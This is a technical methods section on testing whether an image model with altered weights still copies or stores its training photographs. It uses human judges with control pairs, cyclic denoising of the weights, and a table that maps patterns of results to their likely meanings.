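### Asking people, and testing the weights

In the fourth step, people see an output beside its nearest training photograph and say whether the two show the same picture apart from the grain. They should not know which of four kinds of pair they are seeing:

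- an output of the altered model;
- an output of the original model with matched noise;
- a training photograph with the same noise, to show how often the grain alone prevents recognition;
- a held-out image with the same noise, to show how often people see a match by mistake.

With 200 pairs of each kind, chance would typically move a result near 50% by about 3.5 percentage points, and by more if the pairs came from only a few sets of weights. The tester should also measure image quality and count how many different images the altered model produces.

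These four steps test outputs. One can test what the altered weights store by running cyclic denoising on the altered model and counting how often it reaches the 1,000 photographs. Running the same test on a model trained on a different 1,000 photographs, with its weights altered in the same way, would show how often a model reaches the original 1,000 by chance.

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
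|---|---|
| The altered outputs and the noisy originals have similar rates, and denoising and human judges reveal copies equally often in both | The weight change only added noise |
| The altered outputs have a much lower rate, match training and held-out images equally, and are sharp and varied | The altered model draws new pictures |
| The same, but the outputs are poor or nearly identical | The weight change ruined the model or collapsed its variety |
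| Neither denoising nor human judges reveal copies in either set | The noise is strong enough to hide the photographs, so any change of content remains unknown |
| The rate stays low after denoising, but people still recognise the photographs | The copies changed in some other way, such as colour, position or blur |
| The outputs are new, but cyclic denoising brings the photographs back more often than chance | The outputs changed, but the model still holds the photographs |

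One altered model could show several of these patterns at once, since borderline outputs may change more easily than clear copies. The tester should group the outputs by the original model's distance ratio and report each group separately. An average over all the outputs could hide a real change in the borderline ones if many of the others are noisy copies.
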